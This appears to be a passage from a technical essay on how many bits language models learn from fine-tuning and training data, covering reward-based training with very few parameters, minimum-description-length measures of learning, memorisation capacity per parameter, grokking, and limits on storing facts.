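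Learning so few bits should not require many trainable weights. The company used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. At its thinnest setting, LoRA has 3 million trainable parameters in a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. In reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems, that setting matched full training, and a larger experiment with a different model gave a similar result. In supervised training on larger data sets, thin LoRA matrices fell behind full training, and the thinner ones fell behind earlier. The reinforcement-learning result agrees with the bit count but is a weak test of it, because 3 million 16-bit parameters can hold 48 million bits, which is 150 times 320,000.

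### Reasoning in 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides a much tighter test. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains only a handful of numbers, each of which shifts weights throughout the network in a fixed random pattern that contains no information about the task. With 13 such numbers at 16 bits each, training can store at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

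They trained a version of the Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems. The percentages are the model's accuracy on held-out problems from the same set.

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The reinforcement-learning runs used three passes with four attempts per problem, which produced about 90,000 rewards. Those rewards could have contained about 90,000 bits, and the 13 numbers retained less than 0.25% of that.

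Part of the 15-point gain may depend on how the untrained model was prompted and graded. In a second set of experiments in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from another team's work, and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. Harder problems give firmer evidence that training so few parameters improves accuracy. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models, and they suspect that Qwen's original training data included similar problems.

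Models can be tuned without gradients when very few parameters are trained. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) searched for the best values of one to eight TinyLoRA parameters. They loaded a setting, counted how many problems the model solved, fitted a statistical model to all the counts so far, and used it to choose the next setting. Across ten models, this matched or beat policy gradients when there were four parameters or fewer, although outside the Qwen family the two methods often differed by less than a percentage point. On models of 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed on average about 2,000 attempts to pass the final accuracy that policy gradients reached with 101,000. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because each model is scored on the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable token, and the search can optimise that score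 directly while policy gradients can't. Even so, each attempt gives the search only a pass or a fail, so 2,000 attempts deliver at most 2,000 bits.

The 208 bits select among variants of a model whose other weights already hold what it learned from vast amounts of text, much as a call number of a few characters is enough to find an 800-page book that the library already owns. Small supervised fine-tuning sets can also change behaviour a great deal.

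### What the bits are worth

The maximum number of bits that feedback can deliver doesn't measure how useful those bits are. One bit about whether it will rain helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella, but another thousand bits giving the exact wording of the forecast don't. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) formalizes this distinction by defining the value of information as the increase in fitness that it may confer.

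Much of the 1 bit per token in text is incidental detail, like the wording of the forecast or, in Ord's example, the exact phrasing of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Such detail can make up nearly all of the information in the data. In the first section's coin example, only 4.4 of the 726 bits in a thousand flips were about the coin.

Morris and colleagues think this explains why supervised training did so badly with 13 parameters. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so a model learning to reproduce it has to use capacity on phrasing as well as method. In reinforcement learning, rewards over many attempts correlate with the features that matter, while the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the supervised runs used solutions the model hadn't written and the reinforcement-learning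 runs used its own attempts, so the two differed in their text as well as their feedback.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, makes the same argument about signal and noise. It adds that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though its loss covers every token. The essay gives no measurements, but this claim is consistent with the bit count, because a model's own answers contain nothing new about the task except which of them passed. Both methods therefore use the same rewards, but the supervised one leaves out the failures.

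The limit of one bit per attempt also depends on how the model is trained. A 32-bit score would raise the limit to 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. If each step of a task has its own reward, the limit grows with the number of steps. A coding agent that runs a test sees an error log as well as a pass or fail. If its training included predicting the log, a 500-token log could supply up to 500 bits, at 1 bit per token. Thinking Machines therefore suggests that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

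Where the ceiling applies, it matters most for a model that starts with little ability at the task. If no attempt ever succeeds, the rewards have no entropy and training can't begin. This is one reason developers first train a language model on text, and often on examples close to the target task, before they use rewards. Game programs that learn through self-play, without human data, show that win-or-lose signals can still take a program from no skill to great skill over an enormous number of games.

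Ord suspects that because reinforcement learning provides so little information per token, it improves a narrower range of abilities. Training on text from every subject gave models abilities that their developers hadn't planned, whereas rewards on chosen tasks improve mainly those tasks. But choosing a narrow set of tasks would produce much the same pattern even if each reward carried far more information. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more training computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on its answers. A low but constant number of bits per token can't explain that, because it would multiply the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. The number of bits per token would have to keep falling during training, for instance because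 the attempts grew longer.

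## Measuring what a model has learned by the length of a code

The type of feedback limits how many bits a model can learn, but the model may learn far fewer. One can estimate how many it learned from the length of the shortest message that would give someone else the same model. This idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It holds that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

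### Sending the model first

The simplest description of this kind is a two-part code. The sender describes a model and then encodes the data with that model's probabilities:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

Suppose a thousand coin flips contain 700 heads. Without a model, they take 1,000 bits to send. The sender can instead state the number of heads, which takes log2(1,001) = 9.97 bits, and then encode the flips with a model that predicts heads with probability 0.7, which takes 881.3 bits. Describing the model adds about 10 bits, but using it saves about 119. A model with more parameters might shorten the encoded flips further, but it also takes more bits to describe, so the principle penalises complexity that adds more bits than it saves.

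For a neural network, the first part can be very long. Sending a million 32-bit weights directly takes 32 million bits, far more than the 199,000 bits needed to send the 60,000 training labels of MNIST without a model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a shorter code, called the variational code. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior over the weights. Training then produces a distribution over values for each weight instead of a single value, and the length of the model part is the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior. A weight whose exact value hardly matters therefore takes very few bits.

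### Sending only the labels

The prequential code, which the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1984, avoids describing the model altogether. The sender has inputs and labels, and the receiver has only the inputs. Both start with identical copies of a model, the same training program and the same random seed. They then repeat these steps for each example:

1. Both run their copy of the model on the input and get a probability for every possible label.
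2. The sender encodes the true label with these probabilities, which costs its surprisal.
3. The receiver decodes the label, using the same probabilities.
4. Both take the same gradient step on the example, so their copies remain identical.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and an exact copy of the trained model, although the sender never transmitted a weight. Further passes over the data add nothing to the code length, because the receiver already has the labels. The total length is therefore the sum of the losses during the first pass, each recorded before the model trained on that example. Training logs usually contain these losses. Some methods retrain from scratch on a growing sample instead of taking one step at a time. Retraining after every example would take too much computation, so researchers using these methods send the labels in blocks.

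For a coin, this takes only a counting rule. After h heads in n flips, the rule predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips are heads, heads, tails, heads, the rule gives those outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, so encoding them takes 4.32 bits in total. Encoding a thousand flips with 700 heads, in any order, takes 886.1 bits, about 5 bits less than the two-part code above.

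For deep networks the savings were much larger. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the codes on image classification and found that prequential codes compressed the labels far better than variational ones. This was surprising because variational training, unlike ordinary training, directly minimises its own code length. The networks had many parameters, and Blier and Ollivier concluded that a large parameter count doesn't prevent compression. They left open why the variational codes did so badly.

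### The area under the loss curve

Suppose sending the labels of 1,000 examples takes 1,450 bits, and the finished model has a loss of 1 bit per example on new data. If the sender and receiver had both started with the finished model, the sender would have expected to need about 1,000 bits. The other 450 bits are needed because they started with a worse model. On a graph of loss against the number of examples seen, 1,450 is the area under the curve and 450 is the part above the final loss. For example, the labels might take 3 bits each for the first 100 examples, 1.5 bits each for the next 400, and 1.1 bits each for the last 500. These groups would then account for 200, 200 and 50 of the extra bits.

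The excess can serve as an estimate of what the model absorbed because the message lets the receiver rebuild both the labels and the final model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the code length of the labels given the final model from the length of the message, and treats the remainder as the description length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this remainder the regret and gives it the same role as L(model) in the two-part code.

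Both works subtract the final model's loss on the labels it trained on, whereas the calculation above subtracts its loss on new examples. The choice matters a great deal when a model memorises. If the model in the example went on to memorise its 1,000 labels, its training loss would fall to nearly zero, and almost all 1,450 bits would count as information in the model. Subtracting the loss on new examples excludes information that helps only with the training examples.

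For an ideal forecaster, one that knows the prior over distributions and updates it correctly after every example, the excess has an exact meaning. The probabilities it gives to the successive outcomes multiply to the probability of the whole sample, so its expected total code length is the sample's entropy, H(S). Someone who knew the distribution would pay H(S | P). Therefore

expected code length − H(S | P) = H(S) − H(S | P) = I(S;P)

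This is the theorem of Jeon and Van Roy from the first section. The counting rule is the ideal forecaster for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its average excess over 1,000 flips is the 4.4 bits calculated there. About 2.7 of those bits come from the first hundred flips.

A network trained by gradient descent learns more slowly than an ideal forecaster, and this adds to its excess. For example, a learner might count the heads from the beginning but predict 50% for the first hundred flips before switching to the counting rule. It uses 100 bits to encode those flips, where the ideal forecaster uses about 75 on average, so its total excess is about 29.5 bits. Yet it ends with the same model, which contains 4.4 bits about the coin. A learning rate that is too low has the same effect. When measured from the true entropy and averaged over the prior, the excess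 can't be smaller than the information in the weights about the distribution, but it can be many times larger.

A single run can also be misleading. If a coin with a bias of 0.7 lands heads 713 times in a thousand flips, the counting rule encodes the flips in 869.6 bits. Someone who knew the bias would have expected to need 881.3 bits, so the excess is minus 11.7 bits. The code length for a thousand flips of this coin varies from run to run by about 18 bits either way, so an excess of 4.4 bits only shows up in the average over many runs.

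### Surplus and excess description length

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defined the surplus description length as the area between the loss curve and either the best achievable loss or a chosen target loss. The measure was designed to compare representations (different ways of encoding the same inputs) by how much a predictor has to learn before it can use them. The total code length is unsuitable for this because it keeps growing as more labels are sent, while the surplus is bounded. If the data run out before the learner reaches the target loss, the measured surplus is only a lower bound.

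The best achievable loss is rarely known. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replaced it with the loss that the finished model actually reaches on held-out test data:

excess description length = first-pass code length − n × final test loss

where n is the number of training examples. The 450 bits above are an excess description length. If the best possible model had a loss of 0.9 bits, the surplus description length would be 1,450 − 900 = 550 bits. The other 100 bits reflect the error that the finished model still makes. In general

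excess = surplus + n × (best loss − final test loss)

and the last term is never positive, so the excess is at most equal to the surplus. For the coin, the counting rule's remaining error after 1,000 flips is about 0.0007 bits per flip. This takes 0.7 bits off the surplus of 4.4 and leaves an excess of 3.7.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average if training is "population-monotonic", meaning that no update is expected to raise the loss on the distribution as a whole. Each training example is new to the model when the sender encodes it, so its expected code length is the current model's loss on the distribution. Under the condition, that loss is on average at least as high as the final model's, so each example adds zero or more to the expected excess. A learning rate high enough to make the loss oscillate can break the condition, and so can training for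 too long on a small sample.

Donoway and colleagues also state a bound on how much training improves the loss, but it amounts to a rearrangement of the definition. The excess is n times the difference between the average loss of the models during training and the loss of the finished model, here 1,000 × (1.45 − 1). This formula makes the excess easy to compute and explains its behaviour in the toy models that illustrate it in their paper.

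One of these is a task with K separate concepts, which they compare to collecting coupons. Each example shows one concept at random. The model pays Δ extra bits for a concept it hasn't met and nothing extra for one it has. The expected excess after n examples is

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1 bit, the formula gives the last two columns below. The surplus in bits equals the number of concepts met so far, because each adds one bit.

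| Examples seen | Surplus (bits) | Excess (bits) | Excess per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 63 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99 | 96 | 0.19 |

After ten examples the model has learned nine or ten facts, but the excess is only half a bit, because the finished model still fails on about 90% of new examples, hardly better than the models before it. So the excess can fall well below the amount of information about the distribution in the weights, which the surplus can't do on average. The excess per example rises until n = 1.79K, when the model has seen about 83% of the concepts, and then falls as more and more examples repeat concepts it has already learned.

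Rare inputs cause a related problem. If a rule saves 1 bit on inputs that make up 1% of the distribution, learning it lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits and adds at most about 10 bits to the excess over 1,000 examples. Donoway and colleagues note that a low excess is therefore compatible with a large improvement on some inputs. They add that a training set concentrated on the rare inputs would yield a small excess, but by their definition the excess can be far below zero. Suppose the loss is 2 bits on every input before training, the losses add up to 1,050 bits as the model trains on 1,000 of the rare inputs, and the test covers the whole distribution. The final test loss is 1.99 bits, so the excess is 1,050 − 1,990 = −940 bits, even though the model has learned a valid rule. The measure makes sense only when the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

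### Memorised labels and negative values

Donoway and colleagues use random labels to check that the measure doesn't count effort as learning. With ten equally likely classes and labels unrelated to the inputs, a model that keeps predicting 10% for each class needs 3.32 bits to encode each training label and has a test loss of 3.32 bits, so the excess is zero. They state this as a general proposition about random labels, but it doesn't hold for a model that memorises them.

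For 1,000 such examples, the code length in the first pass is about 3,322 bits, because earlier examples don't help predict the next label. In later passes, the network memorizes its training labels. Networks that have done this are often confident on new inputs too. Suppose this one gives 91% probability to one class and 1% to each of the others. On new examples, it is right a tenth of the time, when the label takes 0.14 bits to encode, and wrong nine tenths of the time, when the label takes 6.64 bits. The average is 5.99 bits per label, or 5,993 bits for 1,000 new examples, so the excess is 3,322 − 5,993 = −2,671 bits.

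The weights now contain up to 3,322 bits about the sample, and the measure is strongly negative because confident guesses about random labels make predictions worse than no training at all. Donoway and colleagues' proof for random labels relies on the theorem that the excess can't be negative, but that theorem assumes population-monotonic training, an assumption that fails here. They say elsewhere that memorisation can break the assumption, and that a large negative value is a useful sign of it. Stopping training when the held-out loss begins to rise largely avoids the problem. In terms of the first section's identity, the excess is a rough guide to I(W;P). It doesn't measure the accidental part, I(W;S | P), though harmful memorisation lowers it.

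### Can one label carry many bits?

Donoway and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no label can give a learner many more bits of information than the label's own entropy, which is at most 1 bit. In their example, a learner considers m equally likely rules and sees one labelled input that is consistent with only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from log2 m bits to zero, so with eight rules it gains 3 bits.

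This can happen, but the label's own surprisal accounts for all of it. If one rule in eight predicts "yes" for this input and the other seven predict "no", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. When "yes" arrives, its surprisal is log2 8 = 3 bits, exactly the uncertainty it removes. The other seven times out of eight the label is "no", which has a surprisal of 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules standing. The average gain is

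1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits

which is also the label's entropy, just as with a pass-or-fail reward.

The formal version assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the m rules divide equally among the k possible labels, with m/k rules predicting each. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many labels as rules. But then log2 k and log2 m are equal, and the contrast between a small label and a large gain disappears. With eight rules and two labels, equal division leaves four rules after one example, so the learner has gained 1 bit and needs at least two more labels to settle on a rule.

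Donoway and colleagues also state that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be as large as log2 m even when the label's entropy is small. This is a mistake, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

Their underlying point about fine-tuning still holds in a weaker form. A learner that didn't update would keep needing up to 1 bit to encode each future label, so a few bits that identify the rule can save thousands of bits later. Real training examples can also carry more information than this model allows. A written answer of 50 tokens has far more entropy than a single yes or no. Someone who picks an example because it illustrates the intended task also conveys information through the choice of input, which the prequential code doesn't count because it assumes the receiver already has the inputs.

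### Eliciting a capability or teaching it

The measure is meant to distinguish whether fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has but doesn't show, or teaches it a new one. In either case, the model can fail the same test before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues consider the difference important for safety, because someone with little data could elicit a dangerous capability that is already latent in the model.

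They expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the training set grows when fine-tuning elicits a capability, because the first few examples elicit most of the capability. When fine-tuning teaches a capability, the excess per example should rise at first, as in the coupon model. They summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks and report that both patterns appeared. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-weight model trained on simple stories.

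The best evidence comes from an intervention in which a model was first taught a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. With shuffled labels, the excess dropped to nearly zero.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension and instruction following, and finds that a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by limiting the number of trainable parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed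 95% of it. These results are consistent with the 13-parameter experiments of Morris and colleagues.

A rising or falling curve is harder to interpret by itself. If the learning rate is so low that the first pass hardly changes the model, and the model learns only in later passes, every label takes about as many bits to encode as it did at the start. The excess per example then equals the whole improvement in loss, however few bits were needed to achieve it. Larger training sets usually give a lower final loss, so the excess per example would rise with their size even for a capability the model already had. A model may also quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which can hide its slower acquisition of the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

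Donoway and colleagues also report that methods like LoRA, which train few parameters, perform worse than full fine-tuning once the excess passes a threshold. That threshold is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. With 3 million trainable parameters, that would be 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and over 3 million for teaching. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because parameters that can absorb more than 1 bit each during teaching shouldn't be full at 0.1 bits during elicitation. They leave the cause open, but perhaps a small set of parameters is an awkward means of steering what the rest of the model already does.

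### A code for the model alone

A drawback of all the prequential measures is that they obtain the size of the model by subtraction. In the example, the receiver can't build the model from the 450 bits alone. It needs all 1,450, most of which describe the chance part of the labels.

*Requential Coding* (2026) removes the chance part with a different protocol. The sender trains a teacher model on the real data and a student model only on samples that the teacher generates. The receiver has an identical copy of the student and must reproduce its training, so the sender communicates the teacher's samples and never the real data.

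The saving comes from a technique called relative entropy coding. The sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate the same long list of random samples from the current student. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, then sends its position in the list. If the student and the teacher agree, the sender can pick the first sample, so the message is very short. The average message length is close to the KL divergence from teacher to student, plus a small overhead. For example, if the teacher predicts heads with probability 0.7 and the student predicts 0.5, an ordinary code based on the student needs 1 bit to send one of the teacher's flips, while relative entropy coding needs about 0.12 bits before overhead. The other 0.88 bits are pure chance and don't need to be sent, because the shared random numbers supply them.

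After each message, both sides train the student on the chosen samples, then move on to the next message. Together the messages are a complete code for the final student, since anyone with the starting model, the training program and the seed can use them to rebuild it. One can calculate the length of this code without producing the messages. If the teacher has the same architecture as the student, the calculation takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory.

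The prequential excess is a rough version of the same thing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses these codes to define how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. It considers a teacher that stays fixed. When real data replaces the teacher's samples, the sum of the KL divergences becomes the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

A fixed teacher wastes bits because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between teacher and student. When the student predicts 0.5, a teacher that predicts 0.52 uses about a hundredth as many bits per sample as one that predicts 0.7. The student moves only about a tenth as far per sample, so it needs about ten times as many samples, but the total code length still falls to about a tenth. A teacher that improves gradually can stay slightly ahead of the student throughout training. In the experiments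 in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one.

The messages and the seed determine the student's weights exactly, so the average length of the messages is also an upper limit on I(W;S | R), the information in those weights about the sample for someone who knows the seed. Pensia and colleagues had to add noise to every step to get a finite limit of this kind for real-valued data, whereas the student trains without added noise. The limit covers both parts of the information in the weights, including any accidents of the sample that the teacher memorised and passed on. It applies to the student rather than to the teacher that saw the data.

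## How much the weights can store

The requential code puts an upper limit on the information in one trained model. To find out how much a network of a given size can hold, researchers train it on random data, where nothing can generalise, and count the bits it retains.

### Filling a model with random strings

Suppose each training example is a string of 64 tokens, and each token comes at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then takes 11 bits and a string 704. Seeing other strings doesn't help to predict this one, so if a trained model's probabilities encode it in 104 bits, the weights must supply the other 600. Over the whole sample,

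bits stored = bits in the sample − bits needed to encode it with the trained model

The source of the strings is fully known in advance, so I(W;P) is zero and everything the weights retain is accidental, as with the coin known to be fair. On average, the count can't exceed I(W;S), but it can be lower because the weights may contain information that doesn't show in the model's predictions.

The number of stored bits grows in step with the sample until it reaches a plateau, which is the measured capacity. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, in a 2026 version) measured capacity in GPT-style transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The study covered hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the ones trained on random strings were at the smaller end of that range. Capacity grew in proportion to the number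 of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At this rate, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 of the strings above. If the sample had 100,000 strings, the model would store an average of 36 bits per string.

Training models with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of their weights but increased the information stored by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

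### Why other experiments give other constants

An earlier measurement, first released in 2024, used facts instead of random strings. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after the weights were rounded to 8 bits each. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the test and puts one invented person's attributes, excluding the name, at about 47.6 bits. At 2 bits each, a million parameters could therefore hold the attributes of about 42,000 people.

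Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Part of the difference from 3.6 may also arise because the model must learn the sentences that express the facts, while the count covers only the facts.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters and had to memorise one random label per example. Training also included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Both tend to hinder memorisation, but Song and Ye didn't test their effects on capacity separately.

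| Experiment | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 32-bit training | Random tokens | 3.83 |
| Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 16-bit training | Random tokens | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts in biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Facts in biographies | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Song and Ye describe their maxima as amounts that training achieved on a limited set of sample sizes, not as upper bounds. The same caution applies to the rest of the table. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter as a working range to estimate undisclosed model sizes from the facts the models can recall.

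In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little to find the true scaling. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a random set. Its width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Doubling d should therefore allow far more than twice as many facts.

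This may be compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter. Random facts can't be compressed, so if each fact names one of 1,000 entities, it takes about 10 bits, and a million of them take 10 million bits in any model. Much of that information can sit in the embedding table, which holds d learned numbers for every entity and relation. Basareh and colleagues count the table separately, and in their experiments it grows with the number of facts. If it grows in proportion, the total number of bits per parameter could stay roughly constant while the rest of the network remains small.

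They also cite a theorem that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorise N facts. For a million yes-or-no facts, that is roughly 1,000 parameters, so each would have to hold about 1,000 bits, which a 16-bit weight can't do. Their point about training time is stronger, since the biographies showed the same effect. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) wrote facts into the rounding gaps of 4-bit weights and reached a limit after using only about 1% of the available room. They also attribute that limit to optimisation.

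### From random strings to text

Text is harder to measure because a model can shorten a sentence it has never seen. To separate memorisation from this general skill, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, which stands in for knowledge of the distribution. For a text x:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference − bits needed with the better of the two models

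Suppose the reference model encodes a paragraph in 120 bits. If the model under study encodes it in 90, it has memorised 30 bits of the paragraph. If it takes 130, the reference model compresses the paragraph better, and the measured memorisation is zero. Because this measure applies to individual texts, it doesn't require a prior over all possible distributions, the requirement that made the identity in the first section so hard to apply to English.

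The measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model, which here was a large model trained on the full data. A weak reference would make ordinary skill at English look like memorisation, and a reference that had memorised a paragraph would hide the other model's memorisation of it.

With small text samples, the models memorised until their capacity was full, much as they did with random strings. *How much can language models memorize?* reports that with larger samples, unintended memorisation decreased as the models began to generalise. This is probably because storing shared patterns becomes a better use of the available bits. For example, a spelling rule might take 100 bits to store and save 1 bit per sentence. In 50 sentences, the rule saves only 50 bits, so it is better to use the same capacity to memorise 100 bits of those sentences. In 5,000 sentences, the rule saves 5,000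 bits.

The same comparison may help explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model or the sample grows. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the second fall began roughly when the sample's size in bits exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't show that lack of capacity causes the second fall.

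### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

The 2025 abstract of the same study said that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The 2026 abstract rightly drops the word, because grokking usually means that a model first fits its training examples and only much later in the same training run becomes accurate on new ones. This requires enough capacity to fit the training examples, so grokking occurs in models with capacity left over.

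Song and Ye studied it with division modulo a prime number p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. They trained small transformers on half of all possible problems and tested them on the rest. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training problems, and memorising their answers as if they were random takes about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, that needs about 55,000 parameters.

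Grokking did not begin just above that size, as it should have if spare capacity alone caused it. Models well above that size still generalised as soon as they fitted the training data. At p = 107, a model with nearly three times the required capacity did so in at least one of ten runs. To explain this, Song and Ye counted the passes each model size needed to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems and, separately, to fit random data with the same number of bits.

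The time needed to memorise depended mostly on f, the number of bits in the data divided by the capacity of the model:

passes to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

Memorising data takes about 37 passes when the data fill a tenth of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. The same data fill less of a larger model's capacity, so a larger model memorises them much faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also found that larger models memorise random sequences in fewer presentations, and that sufficiently large ones need only one. Models that had already memorised many random sequences also needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones.

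The time needed to generalise also falls as models grow, but less steeply than the time needed to memorise, so which happens first depends on the model's size. Very small models learn neither the examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger models learn the rule before they memorise the examples, so generalisation isn't delayed. Models above a certain size memorise the examples first and learn the rule later, which is called grokking.

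Ranking ten primes by the size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began, and it improved on a prediction from capacity alone. However, grokking began about 32% below the predicted size, and this gap changed with the training settings. Song and Ye scored memorisation with dropout on but generalisation with it off. With dropout off, memorisation is two to fourteen times faster, which would change the size at which the two times are equal. Their definition of grokking is also broad, since it counts a delay of a single pass if every run shows one.

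The fitted curves gave a prediction that could easily have been wrong: for primes above about 168, models of every size should learn the rule faster than they memorize the examples, so none should grok consistently. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at primes between 173 and 191, but none among the sizes they tested at 193, 197 and 199. This supports the idea of a race between memorizing and learning the rule, at least for small models trained on arithmetic.

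### Eight billion weights and trillions of tokens

Large language models are at the opposite extreme, with far more data than capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights would hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB

They put the training text at about 7 TB, nearly 2,000 times the capacity of the weights. That is probably too low, since 15 trillion tokens at a typical four characters each would fill about 60 TB. File size also overstates the information in the text, because much of the text is predictable. At 1 bit per token, the text would still contain 15 trillion bits, about 520 times what the weights could hold.

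The model therefore can't store most of its training text. Even if it used all its capacity to memorise text, it could keep an average of only about 2 bits per 1,000 tokens. The constant comes from much smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change this conclusion.

An average does not show how much of any particular passage is stored. If a 100-token passage takes 300 bits to encode, 28.8 billion bits could hold 96 million such passages, but would leave no room for grammar, facts or skills. Training also distributes the space very unevenly. A passage that occurs thousands of times in the data contributes to thousands of gradient steps, and storing it lowers the loss each time. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* recounts earlier findings that memorisation increases with both model size and the number of copies of a sequence,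 often log-linearly. A model may therefore store a famous speech or a standard software licence word for word while retaining almost nothing of an ordinary web page.

Facts follow a similar pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses model size and a topic's frequency to predict how well models recall facts about that topic.

### When the facts don't fit

A model without enough capacity to store all the facts in its training data could in principle identify which ones it has stored and decline to answer about the rest. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of trying to store them all instead. They consider a large set of plausible claims, of which a small random fraction are true. The training data includes every true claim, and after training the model accepts any claim it scores above a threshold.

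If the scores contain an average of R bits per true claim and the model accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^−R of the false ones. For example, two bits are enough to record the quarter of the year in which someone was born. A model with only those two bits must accept every date in that quarter to be sure of accepting the right one, so it also accepts about 90 wrong ones. With 10 bits per claim, the minimum falls to about one false claim in 1,000.

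The model can reduce these errors by rejecting some true claims. With 2 bits per claim, accepting only half of the true claims lowers the minimum from 25% to 1.6%, since the bits saved on one half are available for the other. Raising the threshold moves a model along this trade-off but can't remove it. The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow from other facts, because it assumes that each claim's truth is completely random.

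To include such facts, Xu and colleagues add rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about grandmothers makes it unnecessary to store that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two facts are atomic, meaning that no rule supplies them. The information in the weights then has three parts:

I(W;S) = rules + atomic facts, given the rules + which facts happened to be in the sample

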